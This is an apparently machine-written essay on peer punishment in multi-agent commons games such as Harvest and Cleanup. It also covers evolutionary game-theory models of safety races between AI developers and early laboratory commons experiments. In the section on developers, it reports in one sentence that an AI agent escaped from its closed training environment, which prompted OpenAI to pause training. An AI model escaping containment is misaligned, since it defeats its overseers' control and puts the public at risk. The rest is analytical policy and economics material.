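# Peer sanctioning in multi-agent commons games and the enforcement of safety rules among AI developers

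## The games, the terms and the question about AI developers

Peer sanctioning is the punishment of rule-breakers by other participants rather than by a central authority. Economists and political scientists have long studied it among people who share a fishery or an irrigation system, and AI researchers study it in small computer games. In one of these games, Harvest, several artificial agents move about a grid and collect apples, which grow back only near other apples. If one agent in a group of five collects every apple it reaches, it outscores the others for a while, but no apples grow back in the patches it has stripped.

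The other four can keep harvesting with restraint and get fewer apples. They can race the greedy agent to the remaining apples, which kills the patches sooner. Or they can punish it with the beam that every agent carries, which harms its target. Experiments can test whether agents learn to use the beam, whom they hit with it and whether the apples survive. The companies that build advanced AI now face similar questions. Some of their leaders have proposed shared safety limits, but it is still unclear who would act against a company that broke one.

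### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) sets $\gamma$ at 0.99. At that rate an apple 200 steps away is worth about 13% of an apple now, which matters a good deal in a game where agents have to wait for apples.

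A Markov game puts several such agents into one world. At every step all the agents act at once, and the next state of the world depends, with some randomness, on the current state and on what everyone did. Each agent gets its own reward, and the rewards need not add up to a fixed total, so the whole group can do well or badly. In Harvest, an agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself.

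In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet individuals have a reason to defect. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied dilemmas in which the selfish choice brings an immediate reward and the harm comes later. These are especially hard for agents that learn by trial and error, because the agents have to connect a loss with something they did hundreds of steps earlier.

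### Harvest and Cleanup

In Harvest, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The probability that a new apple grows on an empty square where one can grow depends on how many apples are within two squares of it, counting moves along the rows and columns. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the probability per step is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets.

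A small, isolated patch cannot regrow once players have picked every apple, because no apples remain close enough to support regrowth. In an isolated two-by-two block, for example, each square is within range of only the other three.

| Apples left standing | Regrowth chance per empty square, each step | Average wait for the next apple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | about 25 steps |
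| 1 | 0.005 | about 67 steps |
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |

An agent that always leaves three apples can pick about 50 from this block in an episode. An agent that always leaves one picks about 18 (three at the start and about 15 as apples grow back). An agent that picks all four at the start gets only those four.

An agent alone on the block has good reason to leave three apples uneaten. That reason is weaker when other agents are present, because they can eat any apple it spares. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of Harvest with separate patches and calls the last apple in a patch "endangered". Eating that apple brings a certain, immediate reward of 1, while sparing it brings a reward only after a period of regrowth, and only if every other agent spares it too.

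In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river that fills up with waste. Waste slows the apples' growth, and beyond a threshold none grow. Each episode starts with the river just past that threshold, so someone has to clean it before anyone can eat. In Hughes and colleagues' version, new waste appears with a probability of 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the river. Cleaning works only at close range, so an agent must leave the orchard to do it, and while it works the others eat the apples it has made possible.

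Agents cooperate by holding back in Harvest, a commons dilemma, and by doing unrewarded work in Cleanup, a public goods dilemma. This difference affects what punishment can achieve. Hughes and colleagues point out that a fine for over-harvesting directly penalizes the harmful act, whereas fining an idle agent in Cleanup does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

### The fining beam and the time-out beam

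A hit from the fining beam takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Hughes and colleagues deduct nothing for a miss, while Jaques and colleagues deduct the 1 point for every shot. The target loses the reward from fifty apples, as many as the well-kept block of four yields in a whole episode. No one receives the lost points, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points.

The time-out beam comes from an earlier version of the game, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues ran with groups of twelve in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). It removes the target from the game for 25 steps but doesn't directly change anyone's reward. The target loses the apples it would have eaten in that time, which is at most 25, one per step, and usually far fewer. The agent using the beam loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. Perolat and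 colleagues preferred this beam as more realistic because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores.

A fine saves apples only if the target changes its behaviour afterwards, whereas a time-out saves them for 25 steps even if the target learns nothing, because an absent agent cannot eat. A commons in a game with the time-out beam may therefore survive for reasons other than deterrence. The two versions also differ in how fast apples regrow. In the 2017 game, the regrowth probability is 0.01 with one or two apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four and 0.1 with more. Because of these differences, a finding from one version may not hold in the other.

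### How a Schelling diagram shows a dilemma

Players in a grid game do not choose directly between cooperating and defecting, so researchers have to show that the game is a dilemma. They usually do this with a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. Its horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One curve shows the remaining player's payoff for cooperating, and a second shows that player's payoff for defecting.

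$R_c(k)$ is the average payoff of cooperators, and $R_d(k)$ that of defectors, when $k$ of the $N$ players cooperate. Hughes and colleagues require three things. First, a group of cooperators must do better than a group of defectors: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$. On the diagram, the right-hand end of the cooperation curve must lie above the left-hand end of the defection curve. Second, cooperators must do better in a fully cooperative group than among defectors who exploit them. Third, players must be tempted to defect, through fear, greed or both. Under *fear*, the defection curve is higher at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate and a cooperator would be exploited. Under *greed*, it is higher at the right, where many cooperate and a defector can exploit them. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

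Hughes and colleagues measured these curves for Harvest and Cleanup because they can't be derived by hand. In Harvest, they produced cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage cooperation. They then trained groups with different mixtures of cooperators and defectors and plotted what each kind earned. Both games met the definition. Jaques and colleagues add that, in the same diagrams, even exploited agents earn more than agents do when everyone defects, which suggests that greed is the main problem.

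Punishment is meant to lower the defection curve until it lies below the cooperation curve. The deterrence condition is how large and how likely a fine must be to achieve this, and mathematical models make it exact.

### Kinds of punishment

A *sanction*, or *punishment*, is an act that makes a rule-breaker worse off. A *defector* is someone who gains by breaking a rule that protects the group, like the agent that eats the last apple in a patch. *Peer sanctioning* is punishment by another member of the group, as when one Harvest agent fines another, so it would not include the game's programmer switching off greedy agents. Punishment is *costly* when it also makes the punisher worse off, as when an agent loses 1 point for using the fining beam.

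Punishment is *direct* when the injured party does it. For example, an agent has been sparing the last apple in its patch, a neighbour eats the apple, and the first agent fires at the neighbour. Punishment is *third-party* when an agent that lost nothing fires instead, such as one from the far side of the map. Because the punisher gives something up, each agent has an incentive to leave punishing to others. Hughes and colleagues found that a single agent with a built-in dislike of earning less than others could police a Harvest group of five. Any of the other four that harvested with restraint and never fired would be a *second-order free rider*, one who cooperates but leaves punishing to someone else.

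The beams have the same effect on agents that have done nothing wrong. An over-harvester that fines a restrained neighbour commits *antisocial punishment*, which some papers call unjust or misdirected. Agents can also enforce an *arbitrary rule*, which the literature calls a "silly rule". Following such a rule, for example a ban on walking along the northern wall of the map, has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

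*Exclusion* means denying a defector access to a resource, a market, a supplier or a group. Perolat and colleagues ran an experiment in which only one of twelve agents had the time-out beam. That agent drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted most of the rest. It also collected more apples than any other agent, so exclusion can benefit the agent that imposes it as well as protect the resource.

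*Counter-punishment* is punishing someone for having punished. Hughes and colleagues suggest that fear of it affects enforcement, since an agent that polices has a reason not to fine others that can fine it back. *Escalation* is a sequence in which each side answers a sanction with a harsher one. If one agent answers a fine with two and gets four in return, the seven fines take 357 points out of the group's total, and the last six save no apples unless an agent learns something from them.

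### What the developers share

The developers discussed here train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them are exposed to the damage that any one of them could cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists the risks of losing control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and argues that a commercial race to the bottom can make these risks more acute. A company that moves fast gets most of the gains, while its rivals and everyone else share the risk.

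That much resembles Harvest, but Harvest has a known regrowth table, and nobody has one for AI risk. Nor can anyone rerun the industry with different numbers of cautious companies to plot a Schelling diagram. OpenAI has given some testimony about the payoffs. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called the pause "a real competitive cost" and argued that cautious laboratories need shared rules so as not to fall behind. A company that wants such rules has an interest in saying that restraint puts it at a disadvantage, but a lone cooperator in Harvest would have the same complaint.

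A defecting developer is one that gains by breaking a safety rule meant to protect the whole group. It might train a model past an agreed limit, which is close to over-harvesting because the rule requires restraint. Or it might release a model without agreed tests, which is more like staying in the orchard in Cleanup because the rule requires work that takes time and money.

Proposals exist for both sorts of rule. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each laboratory would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,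 the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, likewise call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. For tests, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents.

The possible punishers include rival developers, suppliers of chips and computing power, customers, and governments. Only the rivals are peers in the games' sense. A government has authority over the companies on its own territory, though governments are one another's peers when they deal with a developer abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking for a slowdown, is currently winning the race. It is fair to suspect any front-runner of self-interest, since the one armed agent profited so much from its territory,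 but that does not settle whether the proposed rule is good.

Few such rules bind all developers today. Constantin reported that the proposal Altman and Brockman published on November 30, 2026, did not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Amodei wants the federal government to impose binding rules on every frontier company, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the response outside Anthropic has been unenthusiastic.

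Some American states have gone further. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these subjects is a limit on how capable a model may become. California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats its implementation as unfinished. California's attorney general has legal powers to investigate, and announced a subpoena seeking information from OpenAI about incidents involving its operations and models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a step in an inquiry and does not establish a breach.

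So people often dispute whether a developer is a "defector". A company can deny breaking a limit it never accepted. Even if it had accepted a limit on pretraining loss, it could stay within that limit and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which Kaplan notes the measure leaves out. Kaplan also writes that AI laboratories rarely share their loss figures, so rivals would struggle to see what had happened. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, let every agent observe a running score of each other agent's recent earnings.

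## Mathematical models of punishment, from commons games to AI races

A fine deters a would-be defector when the expected loss is larger than the gain. Let $g$ be the gain from breaking a rule, $F$ the penalty, and $q$ the probability that someone imposes it. A player that cares only about its own reward will keep the rule if

$$qF > g.$$

Suppose an agent in Harvest can get ten extra apples, worth one point each, by stripping a patch. The fining beam takes 50 points, so over-harvesting stops being worthwhile once the expected number of hits exceeds $10/50 = 0.2$. If each of the other four agents fires at the offender with the same probability, that probability only has to exceed 5%, because the expected number of hits is four times as large.

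If restrained agents are also fined, with probability $e$, restraint saves an agent only part of the expected fine, and the condition for deterrence becomes $(q-e)F > g$. With $q = 0.3$ and $e = 0.15$, an agent that strips the patch expects to lose only 7.5 points more in fines than one that spares it, which is less than the ten apples are worth. Antisocial punishment can therefore undo deterrence even if the others fine defectors as often as before. Delay also weakens deterrence. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fine that comes 100 steps after the apples is worth about 18 points, and the required probability rises to about 0.55.

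### Who pays for the punishment

The probability $q$ depends on agents that lose a point each time they shoot. Suppose a shot saves ten apples, worth one point each, and all five agents share them equally. The other four agents each gain two points, but the shooter gains only one after subtracting the point it lost. If the shot saves fewer than five apples, the shooter has a net loss.

This is second-order free riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that even when punishing is profitable for the punisher, it can spread only to a modest frequency. They take this result from *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992). Punishment probably stays limited because a few active punishers already deter most offenders, so one more would take on the burden of punishing and gain little.

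Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, use a game small enough to work through by hand. Their method is evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread through a population when players copy those who earn more. Players meet in pairs for a Prisoner's Dilemma. A punisher cooperates and then pays 1 point to take 3 from any partner that defected. With the payoffs from one of their examples, the player in each row earns:

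| | Against a punisher | Against a defector | Against a non-punishing cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Defector | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Non-punishing cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If a share $x$ of a cooperative population punishes defectors, a newly arrived defector earns $2 - 3x$ on average, while the cooperators earn 1. The defector earns less than the cooperators if $3x > 1$, which means that punishers make up more than a third of the population. This is the deterrence condition again, with $x$ as the probability of punishment, a penalty of 3 and a gain of 1.

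Nothing keeps the punishers' share above a third, though. When there are no defectors, cooperators who punish and those who don't earn the same, so their proportions drift. Whenever a defector appears, the punishers earn less than the cooperators who don't punish. Eventually too few punish, and defectors spread. Punishment is even harder to start. In a population of only punishers and defectors, the punishers earn more only if they are already more than half. A lone punisher earns −2 per meeting, while the defectors around it earn 0.

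In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy he called a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. He tested it in a simulation whose players differed in boldness (how high a chance of detection they would accept and still defect) and in vengefulness (how likely they were to punish a defection they saw). In Harvest, an agent saves 1 point by not firing at an offender, so a 50-point fine for not firing would deter this if its probability were above 0.02. But the others would have to notice that a neighbour had seen an offence and done nothing. To a bystander that missed the offence, a fine on that neighbour looks just like antisocial punishment. The simulation evidence is also fragile, since researchers who rebuilt Axelrod's model could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some parameters.

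Cimpeanu and Han's own remedy is to let punishers give up extra points to advertise their punishments. Some defectors then cooperate with known punishers while still exploiting everyone else. A known punisher earns 1 point from such a player, while a second-order free rider, which cooperates but never punishes, earns −1, so punishing now benefits the punisher itself. Cimpeanu and Han found that the advertised threat raised cooperation even when advertising took many points and punishers lost a lot relative to the harm they inflicted.

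Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively. Acting together would spare each member the losses of punishing alone.

### Punishment can hold up any rule

The deterrence condition, $qF > g$, compares the expected fine with the offender's gain and doesn't depend on whether the rule benefits anyone. Punishment can therefore enforce cooperation "or anything else", as Boyd and Richerson's title puts it. Suppose a Harvest group bans walking along the northern wall, and the detour costs each agent two apples. A 50-point fine enforces the ban if the probability of being fined is above 0.04. If the agents also fine those that fail to fine trespassers, then even an agent that gains nothing from the ban does best by obeying it and fining others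 that don't. The same is true of a harmful rule, such as one requiring every agent to strip each patch it reaches.

Punishment stabilizes whatever rule most members of a group already enforce. It can also block improvement, because agents still enforcing the old rule fine the first ones to follow a better one. Among AI developers, a compulsory safety test that measured nothing useful could be as stable as a good one, provided the companies punished those that skipped it.

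The conclusion weakens if players can leave the game. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues argue that the option to abstain lets costly punishment become established. In their public goods game, defectors spread among cooperators. Abstainers then spread among defectors, because a small fixed income is better than a share of nothing, and cooperators in turn spread among abstainers. Each round of this cycle gives punishing cooperators another chance to spread. Exit also limits which rules punishment can sustain, since a rule that makes its followers poorer than outsiders gives them a reason to leave.

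### What happens when anyone can punish anyone

Most earlier models of punishment allowed only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, dropped that restriction. In their game, contributors pay into a pot, which grows and is then split among all who take part, including defectors. Players who abstain, called loners, get a fixed payoff that is lower than what members of a fully cooperative group earn but higher than what members of a group of defectors earn. Afterwards everyone, including loners, may pay to punish anyone else in the group. The three possible moves and eight possible rules about whom to punish give 24 strategies, of which earlier models had used four.

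Averaged over 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs, cooperators made up 34% of the population without punishment. Their share rose to 87% when only cooperators could punish and they could punish only defectors. With all 24 strategies, it fell back to 34%, and cooperators remained a minority in more than 98% of the payoff sets. Punishment was common and was spread almost evenly across the three groups: 40% of players punished cooperators, 41% punished defectors and 37% punished loners.

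The cycle of invasions explains the evenness. Cooperators gain by punishing defectors, who would otherwise displace them. Defectors likewise gain by punishing loners, and loners by punishing cooperators. Punishment therefore preserves whichever behaviour is established. Strong punishment makes this worse. In the cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, a punishment reduced its victim's payoff by 0.11 on average, compared with 7.45 across all cases.

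How far to trust this result depends largely on the loners, since it is odd for a player to abstain from a project and then give up some of its own payoff to punish those who joined. Rand and Nowak acknowledge this, but in their model loners who punish outcompete those who don't. If the rules let defectors punish cooperators but don't let loners do so, selection favours cooperation again. Removing loners altogether by making the game compulsory doesn't have this effect, and defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type in that version. Laboratory subjects do sometimes punish high contributors, so a model that forbids this leaves out real behaviour. The unrestricted version is also closer to Harvest, where every agent carries the beam and can fire it at any other.

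### A race between two AI developers

A defector in a commons game takes too much of a shared resource, while a developer that skips safety work gains time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models skipping safety work as a choice in a race between two teams, each needing $W$ development steps to reach a commanding lead in some field of AI.

In every round a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs $c$ and moves the team forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward $s > 1$ steps. The teams also share a market income $b$ each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a prize $B$, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always plays UNSAFE suffers a disaster with probability $p_r$ and then loses everything it has earned. A team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk.

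The standard example in these papers has $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$, $B = 10{,}000$ and $W = 100$. Two safe teams finish together after 100 rounds. Each gets half the prize, which is 50 points a round, plus 2 points of market income less the safety cost of 1. An unsafe team facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 points a round, along with 2.4 of the 4 points of market income. Average earnings per round are then:

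| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team | $152.4\,(1-p_r)$ | $77\,(1-p_r)$ |

Both teams are better off safe than both unsafe if

$$\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right),$$

that is, if $51 > 77(1-p_r)$, which requires a disaster risk above 0.338. When the prize dwarfs everything else, the small terms drop out and the bound becomes $1 - 1/s$, or 0.33.

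What the teams would actually do is another matter. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and copy the more successful ones. A team earning $f_A$ switches to the strategy of a team earning $f_B$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)})$, where $\beta$ sets how much earnings matter. With $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, a team that earns 10 points less than another copies it 73% of the time. In a large population the strategy more likely to take over is the *risk-dominant* one, which earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. For safe play this means

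$$51 + 0.6 > (1-p_r)(152.4 + 77),$$

so the disaster risk has to exceed 0.775. The approximate bound is $1 - 1/(3s)$, or 0.78.

When the risk is below 0.34, the teams end up racing, which also earns them the most. When it is above 0.78, they end up playing safe, which is also best for them. Between those values, they would all earn more by playing safe, but the population still ends up unsafe.

In that middle range, the reason to cut corners changes about three-quarters of the way up, at a risk of 0.665, as the table shows. Below that point, an unsafe team facing a safe rival earns more than the 51 it would earn by being safe, so it has reason to cut corners even if it is certain its rival will behave well. This is greed in the sense of the Schelling diagram. Above 0.665, a team does best to match a safe rival, but it still loses almost everything if the rival turns out to be unsafe, so fear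 is the only remaining reason to cut corners. Penalties address greed directly, but between 0.665 and 0.775 two teams that could trust each other would need no penalties.

Retaliating in kind does not help a team win against an unsafe rival. Han and colleagues tested a team that plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. The team falls behind in the first round and never catches up. Switching to UNSAFE raises its income from 0.6 to about 2 points a round, but the rival still wins the prize.

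Exposing unsafe teams does not help much either. In one version of the model, an unsafe team that is caught loses its market income for that round. At a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe team facing a safe one averages about 61 points a round, 10 more than it would get by playing safe. Certain detection in every round lowers that average only to 60. The penalty fails to deter unsafe play because it reduces market income but not the prize, so a sanction has to affect who wins if it is to work in a short race.

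### Slowing the rival

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added such a sanction. Their punisher always plays SAFE. When its rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher cuts the rival's speed in the next round and loses some of its own. They suggest a company might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share and collaborate.

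In the first case, punishment slows both teams equally. If each loses 1.5 in speed, the rival stops and the punisher goes backwards, so neither finishes. The punisher earns −1 a round and the rival earns nothing. Punishing is nonetheless risk-dominant above a risk of about 0.35, because punishers do well when they meet one another and unsafe teams no longer profit from meeting them. This range of risk covers almost all of the range in which the teams needed help.

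With weaker punishment the unsafe team still wins, but more slowly. If it needs $r$ rounds to finish, punishing is risk-dominant when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}.$$

The published formula has $W$ multiplied by $r$, but the inequality it comes from gives $W$ divided by $r$. The corrected version also fits the paper's conclusion that punishers should slow a rival as much as they can. In the standard example it gives these approximate values:

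| Speed lost by both teams | Unsafe team's remaining speed | Rounds it needs to finish | Disaster risk above which punishing is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | never finishes | 0.33 |

In all these cases, the punisher slows itself as much as it slows its target. Han and colleagues point out that such inefficient punishment would achieve little in ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. In a race, it can still work by denying the unsafe team the prize.

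Punishment works better still when it slows the punisher a little and the rival a lot, but it can then do harm. If the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from its rival, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher wins the race and averages roughly 70 points a round, while the rival gets less than 2. Punishers take over at any level of risk, including levels at which everyone would have gained from moving fast. At a disaster risk of 0.1, two unsafe teams average 69 points each a round and two safe ones 51. Enforcing safety at that risk, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation, therefore lowers each team's average by 18 points a round.

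The punisher in this case would gain by slowing its rival whether or not the rival had done anything dangerous. The paper mentions that companies may interfere with competitors for bad reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but its model includes only safe teams acting against unsafe ones. Rand and Nowak found that punishment had seemed so good for cooperation because of this kind of restriction.

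Second-order free riding also occurs here. A safe team that never punishes earns exactly as much as a punisher when there are no unsafe teams. The population therefore drifts from punishers to safe teams that don't punish, unsafe teams then invade, and punishers replace them. The table includes a range where punishing is favoured only if the risk is high enough. In the lower-risk part of that range, the population repeats this cycle when punishment is moderately strong.

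For example, when punishment slows each team by 1 unit, the cycle occurs when the disaster risk is between about 0.60 and 0.78. At lower risks, unsafe teams also beat the punishers, and at higher risks, safe teams do not need the punishers.

### Rewards and prior commitments

A safe team can also spend some of its speed on helping another safe team go faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help costs the giver $s_\alpha$ and adds $s_\beta$ to the receiver's speed, the rewarding strategy is risk-dominant against unsafe play when

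$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha}{3s}.$$

When cost and effect are equal, this is the earlier bound of 0.78, so rewards achieve nothing unless their effect exceeds their cost. At a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3, the bound falls to 0.44, and this is one of the cases in which Han and colleagues found that rewards reduced unsafe play more than punishment did. Punishment did at least as well over most of the middle range of risk.

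Rewards also have a free-rider problem, since a safe team that accepts help and gives none always earns more than the team that helps it. Teams that give rewards therefore stay rare, but they can still displace unsafe teams before ordinary safe teams displace the rewarding teams. When the disaster risk is low, rewards do not discourage beneficial risk-taking. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be stronger once the danger is clearly high.

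Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a way to punish without having to know the risk. Before the race, two teams can agree to play SAFE. The agreement holds only if both accept, and only a team that accepts and then plays UNSAFE faces punishment. There are five strategies:

| Team | Accepts the agreement? | What it plays | Punishes a broken pledge? |
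|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | SAFE under an agreement, otherwise UNSAFE | Yes |
| Signer that does not punish | Yes | SAFE under an agreement, otherwise UNSAFE | No |
| Cheat | Yes | UNSAFE | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | UNSAFE | No |
| Independent safe team | No | SAFE | No |

The payoffs show why this works. When a punisher meets an open risk-taker, they make no agreement, so both play UNSAFE and earn $77(1-p_r)$, the same as two open risk-takers. Two punishers play SAFE and earn 51, minus any points spent making the agreement. Ignoring that deduction, punishers do better when $51 > 77(1-p_r)$, which is also the condition under which mutual safety is better for both teams. The gap between 0.34 and 0.78 arose because a safe team could end up with 0.6 points against an unsafe one. A team that plays SAFE only under an agreement avoids that risk when its rival openly refuses to make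 one.

Punishment is still needed to deal with cheats. In the simulations, open risk-takers prevailed when risk was low, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and independent safe teams above that. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target. Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution, such as the European Union, punished broken pledges, though their model left out the institution's own costs. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), punishing all unsafe play reduces it in the middle range but also suppresses useful risk-taking, while punishing only broken pledges avoids suppressing it.

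If even one rival firmly refuses to sign, the scheme's safe teams race as recklessly as anyone else. This is harmful except in the model's low-risk range.

### More teams, hidden moves and longer races

Two teams are a special case. With $N$ teams, Han and colleagues found, mutual safety is still the better outcome above $1 - 1/s$, but safe play is risk-dominant only above

$$1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N.$$

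For five teams at the usual speed, this is 0.94. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners on safety and wins the prize.

Extra teams also make punishing less attractive. Suppose a third team plays SAFE and never punishes. Under the punishment described above, which slows its target much more than the punisher, the unsafe team moves at a speed of 0.5, the punisher at 0.7 and the third team at 1. The third team, a second-order free rider, wins the whole prize, whereas in a two-team race the punisher might have profited from punishing.

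The results also depend on who races against whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the teams on networks and let each race only against its neighbours. On a regular grid, where every team has the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. Unsafe play fell markedly on networks where a few teams have many rivals and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore focus on a few influential firms. But frontier companies mostly compete directly with one another, which is closer to the fully connected case, where the problem is worst. There are also far fewer than 100 of them, so a result about which strategy spreads by imitation is at best a rough guide to what any one company will do.

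The punisher in these models always knows what its rival did in the last round. If it notices unsafe play only some of the time, the rival runs at full speed in the other rounds. With a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1, the punisher overtakes an unsafe rival only if it detects and slows that rival in more than about 71% of rounds. Below that threshold, the rival still wins the prize, and the punisher has slowed itself as well. The models also omit false accusations, which weaken deterrence in a race for the same reason that stray fines weaken it in Harvest.

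They also leave out retaliation. If the unsafe team punishes back, with the same effect and the same loss of speed to itself, its speed falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the punisher's falls from 0.7 to −0.3. The unsafe team then wins in roughly 500 rounds and, if it escapes disaster, averages about 20 points a round, compared with less than 2 if it had accepted the punishment. The case in which punishment looked most effective therefore depends on the target never retaliating.

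If the race for the single prize takes a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth a hundredth of a point per round and payoffs depend almost entirely on market income. Falling one step behind no longer matters, so retaliation in kind works. In Han and colleagues' formulas, with no detection, the copying strategy is risk-dominant above a disaster risk of 0.25, although mutual safety is the better outcome only above 0.5. Between those values teams are more cautious than is good for them, and they recommend encouraging risk-taking. Detection also becomes a serious penalty, because it takes away market income. A developer that lives on steady sales of successive models is in something like this long race, while one that expects a decisive lead within a few years is in the short one, so they need different sanctions.

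The assumption about who is harmed in a disaster has the largest effect on policy. Han and colleagues first assume that a disaster harms only the unsafe team, then that it also destroys some or all of its rival's earnings. The second assumption changes little in a short race, because a safe team that has lost has almost no earnings left to destroy. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If a disaster harms the public ten times as much as it harms the unsafe team, mutual safety is better for society when $51 > 77(1-p_r) - 770\,p_r$, which is true at any risk above about 0.03. The teams' incentives do not change, so they now race against the public interest at risks from about 0.03 to 0.78. This range includes much of the region where regulation would be excessive under the original model.

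## Laboratory experiments with people

The games that AI researchers give to learning agents come from experiments with people, mostly students playing for cash. If the players know which round is the last, standard game theory predicts that nobody will punish. Punishing in the last round gains the punisher nothing, so players have no threat of punishment to make them cooperate. They can foresee this, so the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In practice people do pay to punish, often from the start, but their groups do not always end up better off.

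### Fines and promises in a laboratory commons

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements alone, fines alone and the two together. In their standard game, eight people receive tokens each round and divide them between a safe outlet, which pays 5 cents a token, and a shared resource. If the group puts $X$ tokens into the resource, it pays out

$$23X - 0.25X^2$$

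cents, which the players share in proportion to what each put in. The group does best at 36 tokens, where it earns 324 cents more than the safe outlet would have paid. But each player gains by adding tokens until the total reaches 64, or eight per person. At that point the extra earnings are only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarizes experiments in which groups shared a resource and could neither talk nor fine each other. Groups with 10 tokens per person earned 37% of the maximum, close to the prediction. Groups with 25 tokens per person could do more damage and earned −3%, slightly less than if they had left the resource alone.

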